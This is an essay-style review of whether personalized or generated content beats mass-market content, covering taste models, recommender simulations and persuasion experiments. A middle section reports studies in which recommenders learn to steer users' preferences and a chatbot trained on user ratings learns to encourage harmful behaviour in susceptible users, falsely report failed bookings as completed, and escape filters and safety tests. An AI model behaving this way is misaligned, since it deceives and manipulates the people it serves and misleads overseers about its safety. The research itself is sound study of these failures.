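With v = 10, r is about 0.3 after one reaction, about 0.7 after ten and about 0.9 after forty. In the equal-split example, the corresponding gains are 4%, 22% and 34%. More than half of the possible gain comes from the first ten reactions.

The formula assumes that all forty reactions are about the same thing, such as how chunky someone likes their pasta sauce. But taste in videos has many dimensions, including subject, pace, humour, music and the presenter's voice. If there are d independent dimensions of equal importance and the reactions divide evenly among them, each dimension gets k/d reactions, and the formula becomes r² = k/(k + dv). With 50 dimensions, forty reactions give an r of only 0.27, and reaching 0.9 takes about 2,000 reactions. Someone who watches 200 short clips a day would supply that many in ten days, whereas someone who watches one film a week would need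 38 years.

The noise ratio of 10 is a guess, and it's too high for careful ratings. Among the women in Vienna who rated art by their own taste, the noise variance was only about half the private variance. A rating of one abstract painting is therefore a fairly good measure of what someone thinks of that painting, but it tells us much less about what they'll think of the next one, which may differ in dozens of ways. A swipe or a few extra seconds of viewing is probably far noisier than a rating, though a platform collects many more swipes and viewing times than ratings.

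A system that learns from other people's reactions, as recommenders do, needs fewer reactions from each user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tests this on preferences between chatbot replies. The method needed fewer than ten answers from a new user to predict that user's choices 10–15% better, on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, than a single reward model trained for everyone. A separate model for each user did poorly because it could not use what other people's answers had in common. *PreferThinker* (2025) takes a similar approach to images, on the grounds that data from any one user are scarce and hard to scale up.

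*P-GenRM* (2026) shows that such a system can learn quickly from a few examples and then stop improving. Given one earlier choice by a user between two replies, the system predicted that user's other choices with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 64.6% with two earlier choices and 72.7% with three, but was 72.5% with four. The system may have learned the few things that most distinguish users, perhaps the length or tone they prefer. Four examples are too few to tell whether it would learn users' other preferences from hundreds.

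In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photos each on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model also interviewed them about their taste. The system trained on the interview and 255 of each person's ratings, then predicted the other 45 with an average error of 0.549 points. People who studied the same ratings and interview notes made larger errors, and the participants' own later ratings differed from their first ones by more than the system's predictions did.

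Beating people at predicting their own ratings doesn't show that Abe and colleagues' system is close to perfect. The difference between a person's first and second ratings includes the noise in both, whereas a prediction adds none of the person's passing moods. If noise were the only source of error, a system that knew someone's stable taste perfectly would miss by about 30% less than the person's own second rating does. The additions to a conventional image model, including the interview, reduced its error by only 2.3%.

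A model can also predict someone's ratings well without capturing much of their private taste. Hayashi and colleagues trained models on ratings of one kind of image and tested them on another. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with a person's ratings. That is about 60% of what a model could reach if it were trained on the same kind of image it was tested on, so the upper limit is roughly 0.47. But the agreement between raters implies that each image's average rating would also have a correlation of about 0.47 with a person's ratings, so a model could reach the limit without knowing anything about the individual. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) warns that when researchers pool all users into one correlation, a system can improve its score by learning who gives high ratings, without learning which images each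 person prefers.

### Where the assumptions could fail

Bell curves have thin tails, meaning that extreme items are very rare, which is why a bigger catalogue helps so little. If appeal has a heavier tail, the best items are much further ahead. Gwern's calculations include the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of each value follows a bell curve. If a typical draw is 1, the best of 10,000 draws averages about 50. If appeal were the exponential of S + P, with the same equal split and a million items, perfect tailoring would make the best item about 3.3 times as appealing as the best one for everyone. Making a thousand times more items for everyone would make the best of those about 2.4 times as appealing as before. Both gains are far larger than with bell curves, which would help Karpathy's case. But if only the shared part had a heavy tail, a few extraordinary hits would beat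 almost anything a system could find by studying one person, and the sceptics would be right about personalization.

**Independent draws.** Real catalogues contain many near-copies because creators imitate hits. If a million clips contain only 10,000 distinct ideas, M falls from 4.86 to about 3.85. The percentage gain from tailoring stays the same because both strategies lose the same proportion. A generator that produced new ideas would gain more than the model suggests, though one trained on existing clips may mostly produce more near-copies. People's private tastes may not be independent either. If they fall into clusters, as they did for Prego's tasters, a company can get most of the benefit from a few mass-market versions.

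The model's company picks from items drawn at random, but gradient descent can improve an item step by step. Suppose appeal depends equally on 100 independent features. An item that is one standard deviation better than average on every feature is then ten standard deviations above average in overall appeal. The company would have to draw about 10²³ random items to find one that good. Baerends's team did something similar to gradient descent by hand with the big green egg.

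A company can also use this search to make one item for everybody, so the search doesn't settle the matter in Karpathy's favour. If it can go equally far in every direction, M(n) becomes much larger in both cases but the ratio between them does not change, so perfect tailoring still adds 41%. Gradient search therefore favours generated content over existing content more clearly than it favours personalized content over mass-market content. It may even favour the mass market, because the company can learn the shared part of people's taste from millions of them, and its prediction of one person's private taste is more likely to fail for an item unlike anything that person has seen.

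**Appeal and preference.** Even if all the other assumptions hold, the model describes only how much someone likes an item now. It treats P as fixed, although experience probably shapes much of it. Bignardi and colleagues cite two twin studies that estimated the heritability of individual preferences for faces at 22% and 30%, so experience could account for much of the variation. A system that changed P would also change which items were best for that person later. This model cannot represent that process, although simulations can.

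If more appealing content causes larger preference shifts, the model's percentages are at least a rough guide to how much personalization could add. But preferences could depend mainly on the amount of exposure, as may be true of the gulls that came to prefer the odd eggs they had sat on. Tailoring would then matter only if it led people to spend more time with the content. Hearing the same hit songs every day for a month could change someone's preferences as much as listening for the same amount of time to songs made just for them.

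## Simulations of systems that change what their users want

The worked model treated a person's private taste as fixed, so the only way to personalize better was to learn more about that taste. If content can change taste, a company can also do better if its users become easier to satisfy. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a system that is rewarded for engagement and can plan or search far enough ahead will tend towards whatever raises engagement, which may include changing the user.

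Researchers have mostly used mathematics and simulated users to study how systems change what their users want, because they cannot observe real preferences directly and trying to shift them would raise ethical objections. Most of the simulations cover only systems that choose existing content for each user. The main exception is an experiment with chatbots, which write something new for each user.

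### The loop in two lines

Suppose content runs from 0 (calm) to 1 (sensational), and a person's taste x is the point on that scale they like best. When a platform shows them content c, two things happen:

minutes watched = 30 + 20c − 30|c − x|

new x = x + 0.5(c − x)

The first line makes sensational content hold attention somewhat longer, but people watch less the further the content is from their taste. The second moves their taste halfway towards what they have just watched. The numbers are invented.

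If a user's taste starts at 0.2, a system that considers only the current round does best by matching that taste exactly, which earns 34 minutes a round and leaves the taste unchanged. A system that plans ahead can start with its most sensational content.

| Round | Minutes if the system matches taste | Taste before steering | Content shown | Minutes if the system steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 26 |
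| 2 | 34 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 38 |
| 3 | 34 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 46 |
| Total | 102 | | | 110 |

The steering system is behind after two rounds and ahead after three. From then on it can match the person's new taste, which yields 46 minutes a round. A satisfaction survey at that point would not reveal a problem, because the person now prefers fairly sensational content and is getting it.

Steering users' tastes doesn't always gain a system more attention. If sensational content held attention no better than calm content, shifting users toward it would gain nothing. If taste moved only 5% of the way toward sensational content each time it was shown, the system would need ten later rounds to recover the attention lost in a single push. If taste also drifted back by itself, losing more than 10% of the shift each round, the system would never fully recover that attention.

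A generator could shift viewers' preferences with a smaller total penalty for showing them items that don't match their current tastes. In this model, many small steps incur the same penalty as one jump of the same total size. But if viewers barely notice small mismatches, so that the penalty rises with the square of the gap, ten equal steps incur a tenth of the penalty of one jump. A generator can make an item for exactly the next step, but a large catalogue probably contains something close to it, so the advantage may be slight.

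### Systems that find the incentive

A recommender graded on predicting clicks can score higher by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a system will change its users in this way. They call an incentive hidden if a learning system does not respond to it. Ordinary training can hide the incentive to change users because each update depends only on the current prediction.

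They found that a seemingly harmless change to training could reveal a system's incentive to make its own future task easier. In population-based training, engineers train many copies of a system at once and regularly replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This favours copies that happen to have made their own future task easier. In one minimal test, a program had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to guess. Ordinary training settled on zero, while population-based training with many copies often learned to guess above 0.5.

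Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site where seeing a topic increased a reader's interest in it, and readers who disliked the top story visited less. Population-based training improved the site's predictions and also made readers' interests change faster and further. The audience also typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. If the average visitor to a real site now prefers sensational stories, the site may therefore have changed its visitors' tastes, or it may just have driven other visitors away.

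The researchers also tried rotating the copies among separate audiences so that no copy benefited from its own earlier influence. This remedy worked in the minimal tests but not on the news site.

A system that explicitly plans ahead does not need such an accident of training. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained one to recommend 30 political articles in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing simulated user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. They added one rule, loosely based on research into polarization, that seeing an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click articles from their own.

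The system learned to use roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify which side a user was on. For much of the second quarter, it showed them content from the opposing side, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them content from their own side, which they now clicked more. It did not do this with centrists, whom the rule did not affect.

These users move away from what they see, unlike the person in the two-line model, who moves towards it. A planning system can evidently exploit either rule, so its success is weak evidence of which one describes real people. The manipulation also earned very little more than a simple recommender that chose sources at random for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with whichever got the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy anyway. But the small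 gain also means that a company in this simulation could have avoided manipulation with almost no loss of reward.

### Measuring the shift and penalizing it

Avoiding manipulation reduced engagement more in a simulation from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with particular tastes also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

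The researchers scored the items that users picked against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their starting preferences, and the "natural preferences" they would have developed if a recommender had shown them random items. With the penalty in the bottom row, the system earns more reward for items that would also score well by the users' starting and natural preferences.

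| Recommender | Value by current taste (engagement) | Value by starting taste | Value by natural taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers one step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the items users picked had no value to them when judged by their starting tastes. With the penalty, the items did have value by that standard, but engagement was 30% lower than when the system planned ahead without it. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company might well object to it.

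A real platform cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. The network's estimates correctly ranked the unpenalized planning system below the penalized one, but understated how bad it was. Judged by users' starting tastes, the unpenalized system's items had an estimated value of 1.28 and a true value of −0.08. An audit that relied on such estimates could identify the worst system but make its effects seem acceptable.

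### Which version of the person counts

Starting tastes are not obviously the right standard, since people sometimes want to change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward, usually scores outcomes with one fixed function R. The paper replaces R with a family of functions R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current state of mind, and lets the system's actions change θ. The same person can then score the same outcome differently at different times.

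Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new ones. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob would give at the time will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The steering system in the two-line model faces the same trade-off. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person, influencing them becomes optimal once it plans far enough ahead.

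Optimizing systems only for short-term results would prevent some of this influence but encourage other kinds. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but makes users trust the site less later, so only a system optimized for longer-term results has an incentive to avoid it.

Judging everything by the person's original preferences has problems too. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will act to keep him one. If Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, a system that serves his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there while he is miserable.

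Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that all of them either risk influence that people would object to or are too cautious to be useful. The most cautious standard permits only what every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets it.

They also point out that the same numbers can describe welcome influence in a different scenario. A therapist or teacher may also cause someone to value things they used to dislike. So even clear evidence that generated content shifts preferences would not show whether the shift was harmful.

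### Chatbots that learned whom to encourage

The chatbot experiment comes closest to targeting that nobody programmed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the chatbot towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot. This imitates training on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which companies can collect for free.

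The conversations lasted one or two turns. Some users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drinking or theft, and rated it higher if it encouraged them to give in. Others asked for help with a booking and rated the chatbot lower if it admitted that the booking system had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drinking and theft and claiming that failed bookings had gone through. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

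Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, because it is unrealistic for every user to reward bad advice. Susceptible users rewarded encouragement, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot could read notes about each user, and the notes on susceptible users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still advising everyone else appropriately.

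Nobody instructed it to look for gullible people. The researchers trained a single model on everyone's ratings, but its replies depended on what it read about the user, and it could get the highest ratings only by treating the two groups differently. Training strengthened whatever connection between notes and replies earned those ratings.

Since the word "gullible" is a strong hint, the researchers ran further versions in which half the users were susceptible and the hints were weaker or arbitrary. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the users who preferred red even faster than it had the gullible ones, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, the chatbot had no notes and the users' opening messages were hard to tell apart. It struggled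 to distinguish the groups in one exchange but managed it in two.

In the hardest version, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot could learn who was susceptible only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

The same training therefore produced tailoring to the user's profile in the colour version and adaptation to the user's feedback when the openings were identical. The adaptation was much less precise. If the 75% and 20% rates applied to a population in which 2% were susceptible, only about 7% of the users who got harmful replies would be susceptible. The other 93% would rate those replies badly, and further training would presumably make the chatbot more cautious. Targeting such a small minority probably depends on clear cues about the user, at least in conversations this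 short.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. They also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training, which often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

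Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved the scores of chatbots that were still harmful, so a company relying on these tests could think it had solved the problem.

The chatbot could do all of this without changing what users wanted. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences. Like the big green egg, the encouragement appealed to an existing tendency.

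Another part of the experiment is closer to steering users. Users who were unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling, asked the chatbot for advice. It learned to leave out the dangers, because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated its later replies more highly. The researchers concede that this reward was unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, to give the chatbot more time to influence users, but the training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

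### Apart or together

In the two-line model, personalization brings people's preferences closer together, although giving everyone something different might be expected to drive them apart. If two people start at 0.2 and 0.6 and a system shows both of them the most sensational content twice, they end up at 0.8 and 0.9. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 planning recommender also moved its users toward similar tastes. But Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender drove left-wing and right-wing users apart, because the most rewarding change was different for each side.

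A broadcaster has an additional reason to make its viewers' tastes more alike. If it shows one programme to two viewers with tastes at 0.2 and 0.6, it loses 12 minutes of viewing because the programme can't match both. It loses only 3 minutes once their tastes have moved to 0.8 and 0.9. A system that can match each viewer separately loses no viewing in either case. Mass-market producers may therefore gain more than personalized ones from making tastes alike.

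Two simulations from 2026 start from real records of what people bought or listened to. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, compared two conventional recommenders with two generative ones, which also only pick from existing products. A language model played about 4,900 shoppers for office products and 19,400 for toys. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper saw five products and picked one, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on the choices. They measured how much two shoppers' lists overlapped, on a scale from 0 for no products in common to 1 for identical lists. The average overlap in the final round was:

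| Recommender | Type | Office products | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Conventional | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Conventional | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally slower to make people's recommendations alike. The office results fit this conclusion well, but for toys, OneRec ended with the most overlap of the four recommenders. Each figure comes from a single run, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. All four recommenders increasingly concentrated on popular products, and this result is clearer.

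Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on Last.fm, a music site, with eight recommenders. They varied how often people followed a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves. On Amazon, shoppers became more alike over time, and with three of the recommenders they were more than twice as alike when they always followed recommendations as when they never did. On Last.fm, which had far more artists per listener than Amazon had products per shopper, always following recommendations made listeners at most about 15% more alike, and their similarity barely changed over time.

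Each simulated person's consumption also became less evenly spread over time. This happened in both markets and however often people followed recommendations, even if they never did, so recommendations can't be the whole explanation. When people chose for themselves, 40% of their options were things they had often bought or played before, which encourages repetition. The measured unevenness may also rise for someone whose tastes never change, because favourites stand out more as a purchase history gets longer.

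Measures of overlap like these would not work for personalized generation. If a system makes every video for one viewer, any two viewers' overlap is zero, even if they are watching almost the same thing. A reward model trained on millions of people's reactions might lead the system to give all of them the same pace, colours and kinds of joke, changing only the names and settings. To find out whether generated content makes people more alike, researchers would have to compare the features of what people see and what they later choose.

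### What simulated users can show

Researchers can use simulations to show that a training method will exploit a weakness if users have it, to compare methods under the same assumptions, and to find faults in safeguards, such as tests that miss a chatbot's harmful behaviour towards 2% of its users. They can do this without misleading a real person about drinking or gambling.

But a simulation cannot show that real people have the weakness, because its designers decide how the simulated users respond. Krueger and colleagues assumed that seeing a topic increases interest in it, and Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing opposing views strengthens existing ones. Simulations that use a language model as the user still contain assumptions, but they are harder to see. Yang and colleagues did not compare their simulated shoppers' behaviour with that of real shoppers, and they warn against using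 their effect sizes as estimates for real platforms.

In the two-line model, whether steering is worthwhile depends heavily on numbers that can only be measured in people. Steering becomes worthwhile within three rounds if taste moves halfway towards each item, but may never do so if taste moves slowly and drifts back. None of these simulations compares personalized content with a single strong item shown to everyone. They show how a system could come to change its users' preferences, but not whether it would change them more than a mass-market hit would.

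## Experiments on messages matched to the recipient

Estimating how much tailoring affects real people requires experiments rather than simulations. The simplest experiments test pure profile-based tailoring. Researchers write or choose a single message to suit facts they already have about the recipient, such as age, party or personality, and check whether it has more effect than a generic message.

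Many of these experiments report that tailoring works, but the result depends heavily on what the tailored message is compared with. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote arguments about American support for NATO. Compared with reading nothing, arguments tailored to the reader moved opinion by 5.62 percentage points, arguments tailored to someone with different traits moved it by 0.96, and arguments written for nobody in particular moved it by 8.37. Tailoring looks effective when compared with no message or a mismatched one, but a campaign would have done better with the untailored arguments.

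Experiments should compare a tailored message with the best generic message, because that is what a company or campaign would send everyone if it decided against tailoring. Ideally, experimenters would find that generic message by testing several and keeping the winner, as a mass market does, but few experiments do this. Outperforming a message written for the wrong person is weaker evidence that tailoring helps, because the mismatched message may put the reader off. Outperforming no message is weaker evidence still, since a good generic message would do that too.

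### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known field evidence comes from Facebook. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues wanted to match advertisements to users' personalities. Facebook did not let advertisers target personality directly, but it did let them target users by the pages they had liked, and the researchers had a database linking those likes to personality tests. For instance, liking the science fiction series Stargate was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" was associated with extraversion.

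For a British beauty retailer, they made one set of advertisements for introverted women and another for extraverted women, and showed each set to both audiences. The campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Purchases per 100,000 women reached were:

| | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for introverts | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| Advertisements for extraverts | 8.1 | 14.4 |

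Women who saw matching advertisements were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw mismatched ones, although matching had no effect on clicks. If the two audiences count equally, the table's figures give 15.1 purchases per 100,000 women for the matched advertisements, compared with 13.6 for the best generic campaign, which would have shown everyone the introverted set. Matching therefore beats the best generic campaign by 11%, compared with 54% for mismatched advertisements. All of the 11% advantage comes from the extraverted audience, where the extraverted advertisements led to 117 purchases and the introverted ones to 90. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

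A second campaign, for a crossword app, matched advertisements to users' openness to experience, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. Users were 1.38 times as likely to click on a matching advertisement as on a mismatched one, and 1.31 times as likely to install the app. Compared with showing everybody the best single advertisement, matching raised clicks by about 14% but lowered installs by about 4%, because the advertisement written for conventional people led to more installs in both audiences.

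The third campaign did compare a tailored advertisement with a generic one. A game company was already targeting people who liked similar games, and this audience turned out to be introverted. The company's standard advertisement used the phrase "intense action", while the tailored one presented the game as a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The tailored version got 30% more clicks and 15% more installs per person reached. However, the campaign tested only one advertisement of each kind, and the standard one may not have been the best the company could have made. Matz and colleagues report further analyses suggesting that the tailored version's general appeal does not fully explain its advantage. Everyone in the audience saw the same tailored advertisement, so it was matched to a group, as Prego's chunky sauce was, rather than to an individual.

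The researchers consider their results conservative because they inferred each person's personality from a single like. But they picked the likes most strongly associated with each trait, and matching may have less effect on people whose traits are closer to average.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in a published letter. Facebook's software tries to show each advertisement to the people in the chosen audience who are most likely to respond to it, rather than to a random sample, so the two sets of advertisements may have reached different kinds of introvert. In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues agree that this can threaten the validity of field studies but think it very unlikely to explain their results. The crossover in the beauty campaign gives them some support, because each set of advertisements did better with the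 audience it was matched to. If the software had merely found better customers for one set, that set should have done better with both audiences.

Later work on such platforms supports the critics' general point. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes a study that used simulations and a real campaign to show how platforms deliver competing advertisements to different people. The researchers conclude that the platforms' advertisement tests do not support causal conclusions as randomized experiments do, but they still recommend the tests to advertisers who only want to know which advertisement will do best on the same platform under the same conditions. The Facebook campaigns are therefore better evidence of the combined effect of matching and Facebook's software than of how personality affects persuasion.

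### Choosing from tested messages

In 2023, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues ran a harder test of tailoring by comparing tailored advertisements with the one that was most persuasive overall. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about one of two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income. They used the results to identify the most persuasive advertisement overall and to train a model that predicted which would work best for whom. In a second phase with over 5,000 participants, those not in the control group saw the overall winner, an advertisement picked at random, or the one the model picked using between one and four of their characteristics.

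Choosing each person's message by one characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the message that performed best overall. Using more characteristics did not increase the benefit. The benefit varied widely between the two policies and was smaller still in a second experiment about a less common kind of campaign, so 70% is closer to the best case than to a typical one.

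This is the strongest evidence for tailoring among the political experiments because the generic message had already beaten other messages. In the worked model, tailoring can add 70% only if at least 65% of the variation in appeal is private. Party alone probably captured much of that variation. If people's responses fall into a few clusters, as the pasta sauce tasters' did, one well-chosen fact can place someone in the right cluster, and three more may only confirm it.

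This experiment tested personalized selection from a small catalogue, not content generated for each individual. David Rand, one of the researchers, adds that targeting may be hard to improve further in politics. A company can see who bought its products and keep improving its targeting, but a campaign rarely learns how anyone voted.

### Tailored health messages

Health researchers were using computers to tailor advice long before language models existed, usually by asking people about their habits and assembling a letter or booklet from the answers. In 2007, Seth Noar and colleagues combined 57 studies of such printed material and found an average correlation of 0.074 between receiving it and the health outcome. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, a correlation of that size would mean that about 54% of those who got the tailored material changed, compared with 46% of the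 rest. The effect varied with what the comparison group received, so part of it may come from receiving any material at all.

In 2010, Paul Krebs and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of tailored programmes on smoking, exercise, diet and mammograms, and found an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations. They also compared programmes that based all their advice on one questionnaire with programmes that questioned people again and adjusted the advice. Effects generally shrank after a programme ended, but the repeatedly tailored programmes did better over time.

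Repeated tailoring is a slow form of feedback-driven adaptation, with months between a reaction and the next message. Its advantage would support Karpathy's side if it came from the adjustment itself, but the comparison was between different studies, and asking people again about their smoking also reminds them to stop. To separate the effect of updated advice from the effect of reminders, a trial would have to contact everyone equally often and update the advice for only half of them.

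A larger 2022 review by Keven Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues covered 702 experimental tests of motivational matching, which means fitting a message to a person's goals or values. For example, a message might tell someone who cares about being liked that exercise is sociable, and someone who worries about illness that it protects the heart. Matching had a positive effect on average. However, a common design compares the matched message with one aimed at the opposite motive, and the NATO figures show that this comparison can be badly misleading.

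### GPT-4 writes for one reader

A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from a few. The NATO arguments were a quarter of Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, which had 8,587 American participants. Participants first gave ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote about 200 words on one of four issues. For most participants, it used between one and nine of those facts. The researchers told it to let the facts guide its arguments and tone without mentioning them. For the generic version, which the researchers call the "best message", GPT-4 wrote the most persuasive argument it could without knowing anything about the reader.

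The table shows how far each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with a group that read nothing.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to someone else | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

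Tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic message on China and NATO, and did not differ significantly from it on the other two issues. On digital privacy, messages written for somebody else worked as well as correctly tailored ones. Almost nothing changed opinion on renewable energy, which most participants already supported. Each additional fact about the reader added an average of 0.13 percentage points to the effect, which was not distinguishable from zero.

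The average difference between tailored and generic messages was not significant either. The reported p-value implies that the data are compatible with tailoring being anywhere from about 3.6 pp worse to 0.8 pp better. That rules out a large advantage for this kind of tailoring, but not one as small as the 0.43 pp that a later, much larger study found in conversations.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons for the result. The strongest arguments on these issues may depend little on who is reading. GPT-4 may also have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately, or it may have written for a stereotype, since training on human ratings can push a model towards a group's most common view and hide disagreements within the group. The tailoring was also hard to notice. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 points more likely than readers of generic ones to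 say the message would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. They were also 3 points more likely to guess that an AI had written it.

In the same year, Sandra Matz and a different group of colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their four studies, messages that ChatGPT had fitted to people's psychological profiles did better than non-personalized ones, according to *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). The two teams' results conflict less than they seem to, because their methods differed. Matz's team matched messages to personality, values and similar traits, and mostly asked people how persuasive they found them. Hackenburg and Margetts matched messages mainly to demographic facts and measured what people thought about the issue after reading.

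Results from other political studies are mixed. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had AI use four persuasive strategies to write messages arguing against participants' existing views. According to Meguellati and colleagues, the messages changed attitudes, but personalized messages were only modestly more effective than a well-crafted generic one.

Two related papers are closer to Matz's approach. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found small effects from matching political advertisements to people's personalities, but it again measured how persuasive people judged the advertisements to be, and it compared matched advertisements with mismatched ones. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* used advertisements that suited people high or low in openness. Matched advertisements kept an advantage even when people were warned, which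 counts against relying on disclosure to protect them. But this paper also used mismatched advertisements as the comparison, so the advantage isn't necessarily one over a good advertisement for everyone.

### Comparisons with human writers

Some newer studies compare AI-written messages with human-written ones, so their results aren't evidence about tailoring. Meguellati and colleagues ran two experiments with advertisements for an invented phone. In the first, GPT-3.5 and human writers each produced one line for people high in openness and another for people high in neuroticism, the tendency to worry. When 400 participants chose among all four lines, the AI's lines got 51.1% of the choices. In the second, 800 participants chose between AI and human advertisements based on general persuasion principles, and they chose the AI's 59.1% of the time. The AI did best with appeals to authority,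 at 63.0%, and was close to even with human writers on appeals to scarcity, at 51.5%.

These results don't show that general principles persuade better than personality matching, because both percentages compare AI with humans, and neither experiment compared a tailored advertisement with a generic one. The second experiment also used much newer language models and AI-generated pictures, and a researcher picked the final version. Any of these differences could explain its larger margin.

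The first experiment contains some evidence on matching. On a five-point scale, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 after seeing the AI's line for open people, compared with 3.69 for everyone else who saw it. For the line aimed at neurotic people, the matched group gave 3.77 and the others 4.15, a difference that could be due to chance. Each comparison is between different people who saw the same advertisement, so open people may just be keener on new phones. A better test would show open people both the tailored line and the best generic one.

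Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations). Only one of the seven studies used personalization, in debates with GPT-4, so the average can't be used to judge whether tailoring works. It suggests that AI authorship alone did not make a message unusually persuasive, at least with models up to early 2025.

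### Donations and replies to abuse

Donations, unlike ratings, cost people money. In each of two experiments, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, 2026) asked about 650 Americans to divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities. Each charity had one short post asking for money. Some posts were generic, some were matched to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were written for someone who differed from the reader on all four. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. Humans wrote half the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest.

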